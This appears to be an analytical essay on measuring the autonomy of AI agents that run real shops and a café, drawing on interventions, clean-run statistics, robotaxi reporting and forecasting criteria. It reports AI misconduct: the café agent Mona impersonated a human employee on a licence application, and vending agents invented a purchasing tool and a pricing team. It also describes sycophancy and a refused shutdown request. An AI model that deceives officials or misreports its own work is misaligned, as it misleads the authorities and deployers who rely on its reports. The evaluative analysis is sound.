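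Waiting for human labour can delay a business, even when the work involves no decisions. Andon Labs paid out refunds by hand, and once, when its team was slow to respond, the AI agent running one shop wrote notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis while it waited. Nobody had overruled the agent, but the shop could not meet an obligation until a person was free. Such labour leaves the agent's autonomy intact, though it makes the business depend on the deployer's working hours.

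In the Wall Street Journal trial, the agents served people who had no stake in the agents' success. Anthropic arranged it because its own staff had stopped trying so hard to trick Claudius and it wanted an adversarial setting it did not control. Reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. The collapse of their kiosk is a single case with unusually determined customers, so it provides little evidence about ordinary trade. But it casts doubt on how much of the improvement in Anthropic's offices would have lasted if staff had still been as interested in getting free snacks.

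### Andon Market

Andon Market uses far more human labour than the office shop but has fewer human checks on spending. Luna has a payment card, which Claudius never had.

| | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening |
| Physical work | Andon Labs | Andon Labs and office staff | Workers whom Luna chose |
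| Purchases | Through Andon Labs as wholesaler | After checking with a human | By card |
| Hiring and dismissal | No employees | Claudius had no authority to hire | Luna hires, but Andon Labs carries out dismissals |
| Financial course | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Losing money |

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna claimed to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to work schedules, without a human approving them first. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. Andon Labs had already caught one of its vending agents inventing a purchasing tool and another inventing a four-person pricing team. Luna's payment card at least makes the claim possible, and bank records could confirm which purchases it made.

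The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Luna needs people to shelve goods, open the shop and guard against shoplifters. Luna found contractors and painters, advertised the retail jobs and interviewed the candidates. The Times counted three workers, while most other accounts mention two. One earned $24 an hour and the others $22, which Luna attributed to experience.

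Luna's mistakes are again useful evidence about who ran the shop. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. In April it mismanaged the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The closure supports the claim that Luna controlled the schedule, because if the workers had been quietly running the shop, one of them would probably have opened it.

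On another occasion, Luna scheduled too few workers for the weekend rush and changed the plan after a discussion with the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Andon Labs also obtained the permits, handles personnel matters and arranges the workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. The permits were part of setting up the shop, and arranging pay protects the workers without changing the schedule. The discussion about weekend staffing was an intervention if Andon Labs' people prompted the change, but not if the shop's own workers only told Luna they were overwhelmed.

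The founders also decided to leave price tags off the goods, so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Most shopkeepers would expect to make that decision themselves. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* credits Luna with authority over "every meaningful decision" about the shop. But it also reports that customers must call Luna to pay because Andon Labs wants them to experience an AI checkout, not because the technology requires it. A rule fixed before opening counts as part of the set-up, but if hidden prices put customers off, the founders are responsible for some of the losses.

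Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer, a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. The bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to figures from Time magazine in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). That average fall of about $7,800 a month is consistent with Luna's estimate. At the same rate, the remaining money would last roughly eight more months, well short of the three-year lease. Luna can therefore decide everything on its list and still depend on its deployer to keep the business open.

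### How Luna dismissed a worker

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first case of an AI boss firing a human employee. The worker was the one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Accounts by Stan and in IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* give this sequence:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. Over several months it gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training.
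2. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Luna proposed a formal warning.
4. Andon Labs asked it to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the job.
5. Luna recommended parting ways.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

A staff member also had to tell Luna about the earlier warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

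One staffing decision, a dismissal, involved at least three kinds of human intervention. Reminding Luna of its own policy and warnings was an intervention, because it had once had that information. Asking it to reconsider after it had settled on a warning was a correction. The final review was an approval gate, because the dismissal took effect only when people carried it out.

Luna had to be asked twice, so it did not decide to dismiss the worker unaided. Andon Labs can reply that the rule was Luna's, the lateness was real, and nobody told Luna which answer to give. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. These points help justify the dismissal, but they don't show that Luna acted autonomously. In 2025 Andon Labs described all its agents as "very sycophantic", and asking such an agent again whether somebody is really suitable comes close to telling it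 to dismiss them. Asking Luna the same two questions about a punctual worker would show how much the questions influenced its decision.

The episode also appears to conflict with the company's stated policy. Andon Labs told Time that its people step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, but being slow to dismiss a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical. Either the policy has exceptions or the company does not count prompting the AI as stepping in, and readers of its announcements would need to know which.

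It isn't certain which model forgot the policy. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran Luna when the shop opened, but Andon Labs' announcement names Claude Opus 4.8. If the company is right, it had replaced the model at some point after April, and the earlier model may have written the policy, which was months old.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona, which hired two baristas. The café took in about 10,000 kronor ($1,068) in its first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and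 named it the "Hall of Shame".

That shelf is better evidence of who ran the café than a tidy storeroom would have been. The baristas accepted the tomato delivery and made fun of it. If they had sent the tomatoes back without a word, they would have been managing the stock themselves. When they warned Mona about the eggs, they explained a fact about ovens and left the menu to Mona, as baristas would with any new boss.

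Petersson also points out that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Passing is evidence that the workplace met Swedish standards, but a café whose human owner made every decision could also have passed.

### The comparison with a human chief executive

People say that human chief executives run their companies, even though staff stock the shelves, lawyers tell them what is illegal, and a board can overrule or dismiss them. Luna also has workers, and in its April post it calls Andon Labs "the Board". If a human is in charge under this arrangement, it seems unfair to say that an AI under the same arrangement lacks autonomy.

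The comparison with a human manager is convincing for labour. Some advice is also acceptable by that standard, since a company lawyer would have warned a human manager about the onions. The same is true of having someone else sign the lease, because hired managers rarely sign one in their own names.

The comparison with a chief executive works less well for the deployer's power over the agent, because a board can instruct a chief executive but can't rewrite her. Anthropic used what it called "more aggressive prompting" to stop Seymour and Claudius from chatting all night about eternal transcendence, and better prompts to curb the unwise discounts. It also replaced the model behind Claudius twice and kept the name. Andon Labs intends to do the same with Luna. "We'll change those models as new ones are released," Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.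 The company also gave its vending agents a place for private notes and read what they wrote there, although it had told them that nobody else could.

A human manager who dislikes her board's orders can argue, resist or resign, and if she leaves, she takes her experience with her. If the board replaces her, people can see that the company has a new manager, and they don't credit her successor with her results. The deployer of an AI agent can replace it overnight and keep the same name on the emails, so people may not know that the manager has changed.

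The comparison between a deployer and a company's board fails when the deployer uses its power to change the agent, as it did repeatedly in Project Vend. Boards also change how managers behave, through coaching, targets and pay, and a power the deployer never uses doesn't affect the agent's decisions. But a board that called its chief executive whenever a deal looked foolish, changed how she worked every few weeks and approved each purchase would be running the company itself.

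For anyone worried about losing control of AI systems, the power to shut an agent down matters even when nobody uses it. Before the Fortune conference, a staff member asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal was reasonable because the staff member was a customer, and customers have no right to close a shop. It would have been alarming if Vendo had refused the same request from Andon Labs. The company reported in 2025 that none of its agents had refused to let it shut them down.

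### What the law reserves for people and companies

Petersson told USA Today that the founders "did have to sign the lease" but that Luna otherwise has full autonomy, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. They had to sign because US law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts and answer for its debts in court. Luna therefore cannot be a tenant, an employer or a borrower. Companies are legal persons, so any lender that approved Luna's credit application would in effect have been lending to Andon Labs.

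Most of these rules require a legal person behind an act, not a human who decides on it.

| Act | What the law requires | What an agent can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stock | A person or company that the purchase binds | What to buy, from whom and at what price |
| Leasing a shop | A person or company as tenant, and for a long lease usually a signed document | Which premises, and on what terms |
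| Employing staff | A person or company as employer | Whom to hire, and who works when |
| Sitting on the board of a Delaware corporation | A human being | Nothing as a director, though it can advise |
| Dismissing someone by automated decision in the EU | In many cases, a right to have a human review it | What to recommend |

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other US state have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no one reviewed the terms. Anthropic chose to have a human check Claudius's purchases, though the law did not require it. A deployer that says the law requires human approval should be able to cite the rule.

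An agent can still be said to have run a business if a person signed something as a formality. Andon Labs' signature on the lease seems to have been more than a formality. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna designed the shop after the company had signed, so people evidently picked the site. That choice would count against a claim that an AI founded the business, but not against a claim that it managed stock, prices, suppliers and staff, because the choice came before the run and concerned where to trade.

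Even a purely formal signature has financial consequences. Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, and Luna received $100,000 for everything. If the shop cannot earn the difference, the tenant owes it, so the landlord was relying on Andon Labs' credit and not on Luna's prospects. The signature may not show who chose the candles, but it is financial support, and anyone testing whether the shop is solvent without subsidy has to count it.

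Formal employment also protects workers and can limit the AI's control over staffing. Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay and legal protections so that nobody's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone". Its role as employer would be a formality if it carried out every lawful staffing decision Luna made, but reviewing a dismissal gives the reviewers the power to block it. In April, Luna claimed that it could "technically" fire people, but by August it was making recommendations.

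Sometimes the law requires human judgement. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Even under some of the exceptions, they can ask for human review, and European regulators have said that the reviewer must have the authority to change the result. If Mona tried to dismiss a barista in Stockholm, a manager who signed without reading might not satisfy that rule. To satisfy it, the manager would have to make part of the decision. The honest course is to leave dismissals off the list of decisions the agent makes and to say so, even though the agent then controls less than an ordinary café manager does.

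Mona got around such rules in a way that should not count in its favour under any criterion. Observer reported that it impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for a licence to sell alcohol, because it believed that officials would give priority to a human. Anyone counting human approvals would have counted this application as coming from a person, though the employee had approved nothing. An evaluator who treats signatures as formalities therefore still has to ask the people named whether they signed.

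## How few interventions, and over how long

Once a deployer has logged every intervention, somebody still has to decide whether there were too many. The usual starting point is a rate. If people intervened *N* times in *T* days,

interventions per day = *N* / *T*

mean time between interventions = *T* / *N*

A shop with four interventions in 100 days averages 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days. If interventions come at random at a steady rate λ, the chance of going *t* days without one is e^(−λ*t*). An owner who takes a two-week holiday therefore has a 57% chance of not having to intervene if the average is one every 25 days, and an 86% chance if it is one every 90 days.

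### Counting approvals and rescues

Days are an awkward unit for a shop whose agent makes two decisions on Monday and two hundred on Tuesday. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how researchers build and test agents, divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the agents took. Many steps are trivial, though, such as opening an email. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a ratio for laboratory agents that counts only the decisions that matter:

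*R*<sub>H</sub> = *N*<sub>gate</sub> / *N*<sub>decision</sub>

This is the mandatory human-intervention rate. *N*<sub>decision</sub> is the number of consequential decisions, and *N*<sub>gate</sub> is the number of points at which ordinary work cannot continue until a person acts. Monitoring, emergency stops and constraints set at the start don't count as gates.

Suppose a shop's agent makes 400 consequential decisions in 100 days, and 20 of them need the owner's consent. Its rate is 20/400, or 5%. The owner also steps in four times without being asked, once to cancel an order and three times to correct prices. The rate stays at 5% because the agent didn't need her consent in those cases and would have carried on without her. Including these rescues would raise the rate to 24/400, or 6%, which is more complete but counts a routine approval and a rescue equally. Reporting the two separately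 would be more informative, with 5% of decisions needing consent and an unplanned rescue every 25 days on average.

A deployer can also lower the rate by bundling approvals. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs one human approval for a whole campaign, covering the objective, the method, the candidate samples and the budget. It can then submit samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements by itself. If the shop's owner replaced her 20 approvals with one approval of a season's buying plan, the rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%. The agent has gained real control if the plan sets only a budget, but if the plan lists every product and quantity, the owner makes the same choices, only earlier. In that case, counting the decisions that needed her consent instead of the number of times she gave it would keep the rate at 5%.

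The denominator is just as easy to manipulate. An agent that reviews 50 prices every morning makes 5,000 pricing decisions in 100 days, and counting them all would bring the rate below 0.4%. The deployer therefore has to specify before the run which decisions are consequential.

None of these figures shows how much difference the owner's approvals made. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than on paper. It recommends recording how long each approval took and how often the reviewer edited or rejected a proposal. Testers can also insert plainly wrong proposals, with the actions blocked, to see whether the reviewer notices. Approvals given without review still count as interventions, but these records would show whether the owner chose the stock or only clicked a button.

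A low rate can also mean that nobody helped a failing shop. If the owner lets her shop go bankrupt without stepping in, its intervention rate is zero. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) avoids this problem with TCR@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. For shops, the task might be a month of solvent trading. If an agent completes six of 12 such months unaided and three more with one intervention each, its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@1 is 75%. The bankrupt shop fails the task at every value of *k*, and readers can choose *k* according to how much help they accept.

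### Why ten password resets can matter less than one cancelled order

Suppose one agent loses its password ten times in a year, and a person resets it each time. Another agent needs help only once, when its owner stops a non-refundable order that would have spent the shop's entire $10,000 and left nothing for rent. Without help, the first agent would have lost perhaps a day's trade each time, while the second would have bankrupted its shop. By a simple count of interventions, though, the first agent is ten times worse.

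Weights can correct this only if they cover a wide enough range. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a safety measure that weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm. If an evaluator applied those weights to interventions and added them up, the ten resets would score 2.5 and the cancelled order 1, so the forgetful agent would still look worse.

An evaluator could get a wider scale by weighting each intervention by the loss it prevented, as a share of the shop's capital. If a day's closure costs $40 in profit, the ten resets together come to 4% and the cancelled order to 100%. But the size of each loss is a guess, because the loss never happened. The cancelled order might have sold out in a week, and a deployer defending its agent will be inclined to think so. A measure based on money would also miss some serious mistakes, such as the onion contract that Claudius nearly agreed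 to, which might have made a profit but would have been illegal.

Delay matters too. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the problems people have with agents, proposes measuring time to recovery as well as how often users step in. A one-minute password reset can close a shop for three days if the only person who can do it is away for a long weekend.

No set of weights will suit every reader, so the deployer should fix them before the run and publish the full list of interventions beside the weighted total. If the shop would have become insolvent without an intervention, nobody should describe the run as autonomous operation, whatever the total, because the business did not survive on the agent's decisions.

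### Disengagements in self-driving cars

California has more experience than most places with counting interventions. Its 2018 rules required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles the cars had driven in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had to be disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, defines a disengagement under those rules as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

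Dividing miles by disengagements gives the driving equivalent of the mean time between interventions, but the results were a poor way to rank companies. Each company used its own judgement to decide whether safety had required its drivers to take over. Official descriptions of the reporting duty also differ. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could therefore have reported very different numbers. A car on quiet suburban streets also needs less help than one in a city centre. The duty applied only to cars under a testing permit, so a company's cars were no longer counted once they moved to a deployment permit.

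The measure also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, since this could improve their figures. A shop's owner is similarly tempted to let a foolish order through on the last day of a month without interventions.

Interventions are harder still to count in cars with nobody at the wheel, because help comes from a distance. California distinguishes a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal so that it can continue. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Congress that its remote staff had never driven its cars on US roads and that the cars can reject their suggestions. But if a car requests help getting round a blocked lane and follows the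 assistant's advice, the assistant has made part of a driving decision, even though the car could have rejected the advice.

How often remote staff step in is not public. Senator Ed Markey's office sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and none disclosed the frequency. Markey wrote to the federal road-safety regulator that their refusal raised questions about the cars' "true level of autonomy".

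Staffing figures don't measure how often humans intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If every car is on the road and each assistant handles one request an hour, each car sends a request about once every 43 hours. With the same staffing, if each assistant handles a request every five minutes, each car sends one about every three and a half hours.

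In April 2026 California abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV explained that they had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report different things:

| Report | What it counts | Permits it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
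| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Sudden braking above a set force on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Total distance | Testing and deployment |

These categories are narrower and easier to check, and an immobilisation report must include how many minutes the car was stuck. They suit a safety regulator, which has little use for reports of takeovers made out of caution, but someone asking how autonomous the car is would want to know about those takeovers. Most remote advice also still goes unreported. If a remote assistant's suggestion gets a car moving again, the car does not count as immobilised, so only advice that fails leads to a report.

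A deployer reporting on a shop could avoid both problems by logging every human action, with its cause and duration, and letting readers pick the ones that matter to them.

### Four kinds of duration

"The agent ran for a year" can mean that a year passed on the calendar or that a simulator's clock advanced by 365 days in an afternoon. At least four kinds of duration appear in claims about agents.

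| Duration | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time on the calendar, including nights and waiting | The iPhone app experiment, which took more than ten days |
| Active time | Time the agent spends working | About 45 minutes to build and submit that app, plus later checks |
| Simulated time | Time on a simulator's clock | The 365 days of a MerchantBench store |
| Human task time | Time a skilled person would need for the same work | METR's time horizon |

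Elapsed time matters most for a claim about running a business, because rent, deliveries and complaints come up as time passes. A report should also give the number of decisions the agent made, because a shop that closes for January adds 31 days without intervention even though the agent decides nothing.

A test in simulated time can show whether an agent keeps accurate records through a long sequence of events, but not whether the server stays up for a year or whether somebody has to renew an expired payment card.

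METR's time horizon is the figure readers most easily mistake for unattended running time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

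A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person 16 hours, or two working days. The model itself might need 40 minutes. The figure doesn't mean that an owner could leave the model alone for 16 hours, since about half of such attempts fail and METR's tests have no real customers or consequences.

The horizon also can't be converted into days of running a shop. Suppose managing a shop took eight hours of human work a day and consisted entirely of 16-hour tasks. A 30-day month would contain 15 of them, and if the outcomes were independent, the model's chance of completing them all would be 0.5<sup>15</sup>, or about one in 33,000. That estimate is far too pessimistic for a real shop, where most tasks are short and a manager can fix earlier mistakes, but an optimistic estimate would have no better basis.

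### How long agents work without people

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured the length of turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

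Short turns are not evidence that Claude needed constant help, because a turn can end when the work is finished. Long turns don't prove that the work was difficult either, since a faster model would finish the same job sooner. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. But it found that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. This suggests that people were choosing to leave the agent alone for longer, and that models could already have worked with less supervision than they had. Anthropic supports this by contrasting METR's five hours with its own longest turns of about 42 minutes, though it acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence, because an agent might do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

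Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This measure is closer to what a shop owner wants to know, but calculating a rate over time would also require the length of the sessions.

The study also shows that counting approvals can mislead. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving everything in advance and stepped in when something looked wrong. The mandatory human-intervention rate would reflect only the fall in approvals, not the rise in interruptions.

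Physicists at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory report that an agent they developed worked for much longer stretches. In *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026), the agent measured graphene devices in a cryostat, a very cold chamber, to find out how the layers of carbon were stacked. Two sessions using Claude Fable 5 and the laboratory's full knowledge base took 13 and 14 active hours, and nobody intervened in one of them. In a blinded trial on two devices, the agent reached the same conclusions as an expert whose answers the team had sealed beforehand.

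In the other trial session, the agent raised a safety concern and waited 11.4 hours for the operator's ruling. The team's timeline leaves out that wait because it counts only active hours. This is reasonable for judging how much work the agent did, but a shop would still owe rent while it waited. Slow measurements, some of which normally last many hours, also took up much of the active time. A 14-hour session shows that the agent kept a demanding experiment on course, but not that it made decisions continuously.

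The trial's protocol required the team to publish every session, so it could not report only the one that ran without intervention. Few claims about hours of autonomous work come with the same assurance against selective reporting.

### What a clean run proves

If nobody intervenes, *N* is zero and the mean time between interventions, *T*/*N*, is undefined. A run with no interventions still limits how high the true intervention rate could plausibly be.

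Assume again that interventions come independently at a constant rate of λ a day. The chance of none in *T* days is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

If an agent runs for *T* days without intervention, the upper bound on its intervention rate is about 3/*T* a day. Thirty clean days therefore give an upper bound of 3/30, or 0.1 a day, so the agent may still need help every ten days on average and have had a lucky month. By the same standard, a clean 14-hour session rules out only agents that need help more often than about once every 4.7 hours. Showing that an agent needs help less than once in 90 days takes about 270 clean days.

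One intervention doesn't ruin the demonstration, but it makes it longer.

| Interventions during the run | Upper bound on the daily rate | Days needed to show fewer than one in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / *T* | 270 |
| 1 | 4.74 / *T* | 427 |
| 2 | 6.30 / *T* | 567 |

Requiring a run with no interventions would reject many good agents. An agent that needs help on average once every 270 days, three times better than the target, has only a 37% chance of getting through 270 days without any. To have a 90% chance, it would have to average about seven years between interventions. Allowing one or two interventions over a longer run would reject fewer good agents without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

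The bound also holds only if the deployer chose the run before knowing how it would turn out. If a deployer has five shops that each need help every ten days on average, the chance that at least one goes 30 days without help is about 23%. By announcing only a shop that did, the deployer can claim a month without intervention even though its agent still needs help every ten days on average.

### Why businesses break the constant-rate assumption

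An agent may need more help as its own mistakes accumulate. A wrong stock count in its notes in week two can lead to a bad order in week ten. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to work with their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs the same agents could fix from a clean start.

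Longer tasks also fail more often simply because they have more steps that can fail, an effect that Peng and colleagues separate from this one. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time, even though the fourth is no harder than the first. A constant rate allows for that effect, but not for a fourth repair that is harder because of the first three. Such decline isn't inevitable, since the best models in Vending-Bench 2 kept using their tools at a steady rate for a simulated year, but a short run can't rule it out.

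Running more shops for a month each gives better evidence about the first month but doesn't test later months. Suppose the daily rate of interventions on day *t* is *t*/9,000, so the agent needs help at a rate of once in 300 days on day 30 and once in 33 days by day 270. A shop then has a 95% chance of getting through its first 30 days without an intervention. If a deployer ran nine such shops for 30 days each and counted 270 shop-days, there would be a 64% chance that none of them needed an intervention. The 3/*T* rule would then support a claim of fewer than one intervention in 90 days. One shop running for the full 270 days would have less than a 2% chance of needing no interventions.

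The rate can also fall, if most problems happen early in the run. Reporting interventions month by month would show whether the rate is rising or falling, which an average over the whole run would hide.

Other interventions are needed only at particular times, and a run has to include those times to test the agent, however many ordinary days it covers. A 270-day run that began on 1 May would end in late January, before a tax return due in April. Even if nobody intervened, the run would not show whether the agent could file the return. It would also miss an Easter rush, an insurance renewal in March and, for Andon Market, the end of a three-year lease.

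Many interventions can also be needed at once. When a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. An average rate of requests for help would not have predicted that day, because one event stopped many cars at once. Similarly, if a deployer runs a hundred shops on one model and a wholesaler changes its website, all hundred agents may need a person on the same morning.

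How long a run must be to count as "sustained" therefore depends on the business. The run has to be long enough to support the claimed intervention rate, and it has to include at least one full cycle of each of the agent's recurring duties. If a shop's agent handles the taxes, the run has to last at least a year, even if 270 days would be enough to support the rate statistically. The agent also has to keep its memory throughout, because wiping its notes every month would turn the run into a series of one-month runs.

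Model upgrades scheduled in advance don't interrupt that year if the claim is about the whole system. Leaving the lease to the owner is also reasonable, since otherwise nobody could call Andon Market's operation sustained before 2029.

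## Written thresholds and whether they can be decided

Even when we know how often people stepped in, and over how many months, someone still has to choose a threshold, the level of performance that counts as good enough. Forecasting sites, where users estimate the probability of future events, already have several thresholds for AI-run businesses, along with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding each question. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, one such site, explains that everyone should understand "beforehand and afterward" which outcomes count, but questions about AI businesses often don't meet that standard.

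### A million dollars from a hundred thousand

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if people who exchange messages with it mistake it for a human. Suleyman objected that this doesn't measure what a system can do. In his version, an AI passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to detect programs that achieve complex tasks with "minimal human intervention", according to an account quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*.

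Suleyman gave more detail in MIT Technology Review that July, in a passage that Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* reproduces. Somebody would tell the AI to "go make $1 million" on a retail web platform in "a few months". The AI would do all the work, including designing products and negotiating contracts, though a human would still "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line".

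Even the $1 million target is ambiguous. Fortune treats it as the final amount, while The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* treats it as profit. An agent that finished with $1,050,000 would therefore pass under Fortune's reading and fail under The Decoder's. The remaining clauses are ambiguous in similar ways.

| Clause | Stricter reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
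| Make $1 million | Earn it as profit | Take it in sales, perhaps at a loss |
| In a few months | Three months, so the money must more than double every month | Twelve months, so growth of about 21% a month is enough |
| On a retail web platform | A marketplace such as Amazon | Any website that sells goods |
| A human approves various points | Consent to a few formal steps | Consent to every purchase |

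Suppose an agent makes $1.2 million in three months on Amazon while its owner approves each of its 500 orders. Suleyman allowed approvals but set no limit on them, so his wording doesn't determine whether this agent passed his test.

The test has also changed as people have retold it. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes a January 2026 version that requires the agent to make the money "legally" and mentions no retail platform or deadline. Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* describes the same version as a test of whether agents can plan and act within real-world rules. This version excludes fraud but allows investment and gambling, because the agent no longer has to use a retail platform. Directions on Microsoft (2025) had already described the test as one in which an AI could invest the $100,000. Hackaday's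 *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most humans would fail such a test, and suggested an Excel script that studied mutual funds as a possible contestant.

Without the retail clause, an AI could pass by winning a single bet, without running a business. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten. If a deployer gave 22 agents $100,000 each and every agent bet it all this way, there would be a 90% chance that at least one finished with $1 million.

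Forecasts for the test vary widely. In 2023 Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder. In December 2025 he expected agents to pass the test within another two years, according to notes on the podcast *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) were less confident. In November 2025, 64 of them put the chance of success before 2030 at 13%. An earlier reading, from 58 forecasters, was 17.8%, with a spread from 8% to 61%. All these figures predate the models that now lead Vending-Bench.

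Forecasters may disagree that much about AI, or they may have different events in mind. Wording alone can produce a gap this large. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from 5% to 80% for a forecasting question about a hit song created by AI, depending on the judging criteria.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write, has a more exact version of Suleyman's test. To pass, an AI must make a net income of at least $1 million within 12 months, starting with at most $100,000, and be the "final decision-maker". It may employ people, and its owners may do what the law requires a human to do. In April 2025, traders gave a 15% chance of a credible report by August 2026 that an AI had passed.

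This version would exclude the agent whose owner approved 500 orders, since no law required those approvals. But it lets the AI hire somebody to judge a design, provided the AI approves how that person will decide. An AI could then hire an experienced manager, approve her methods and leave her to run the shop. The wording doesn't settle whether the AI would still be the final decision-maker.

### Ten thousand dollars from a hundred

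A smaller sum doesn't make the question easier to decide. In Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, the conditions are:

- The AI earns more than $10,000 from voluntary transactions with another party.
- The money does not come from financial trading, or from an activity such as gambling in which a deployer could easily run many agents and have some win by chance.
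- The AI starts with only an internet connection and at most $100.
- Its instruction is as abstract as "go and earn money".
- It receives no further resources and no direct human intervention.
- It may use a pseudonym, but somebody must confirm that the earner is an AI.

In December 2025, shortly before the market was due to close on 1 January, traders gave this an 11% chance.

Some of these conditions are well chosen because they exclude cases that a $10,000 target alone would not. The ban on gambling excludes the 22 agents that made tenfold bets, and the requirement for an abstract instruction excludes a reseller that only follows its programmer's rules.

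The conditions on human help are much weaker. A trader asked whether a human could perform acts that the law reserves for people, and "to what extent" the AI could hire humans. The reply was only "Yes," which permits signatures and some hired help but sets no limit on how much help the AI can hire.

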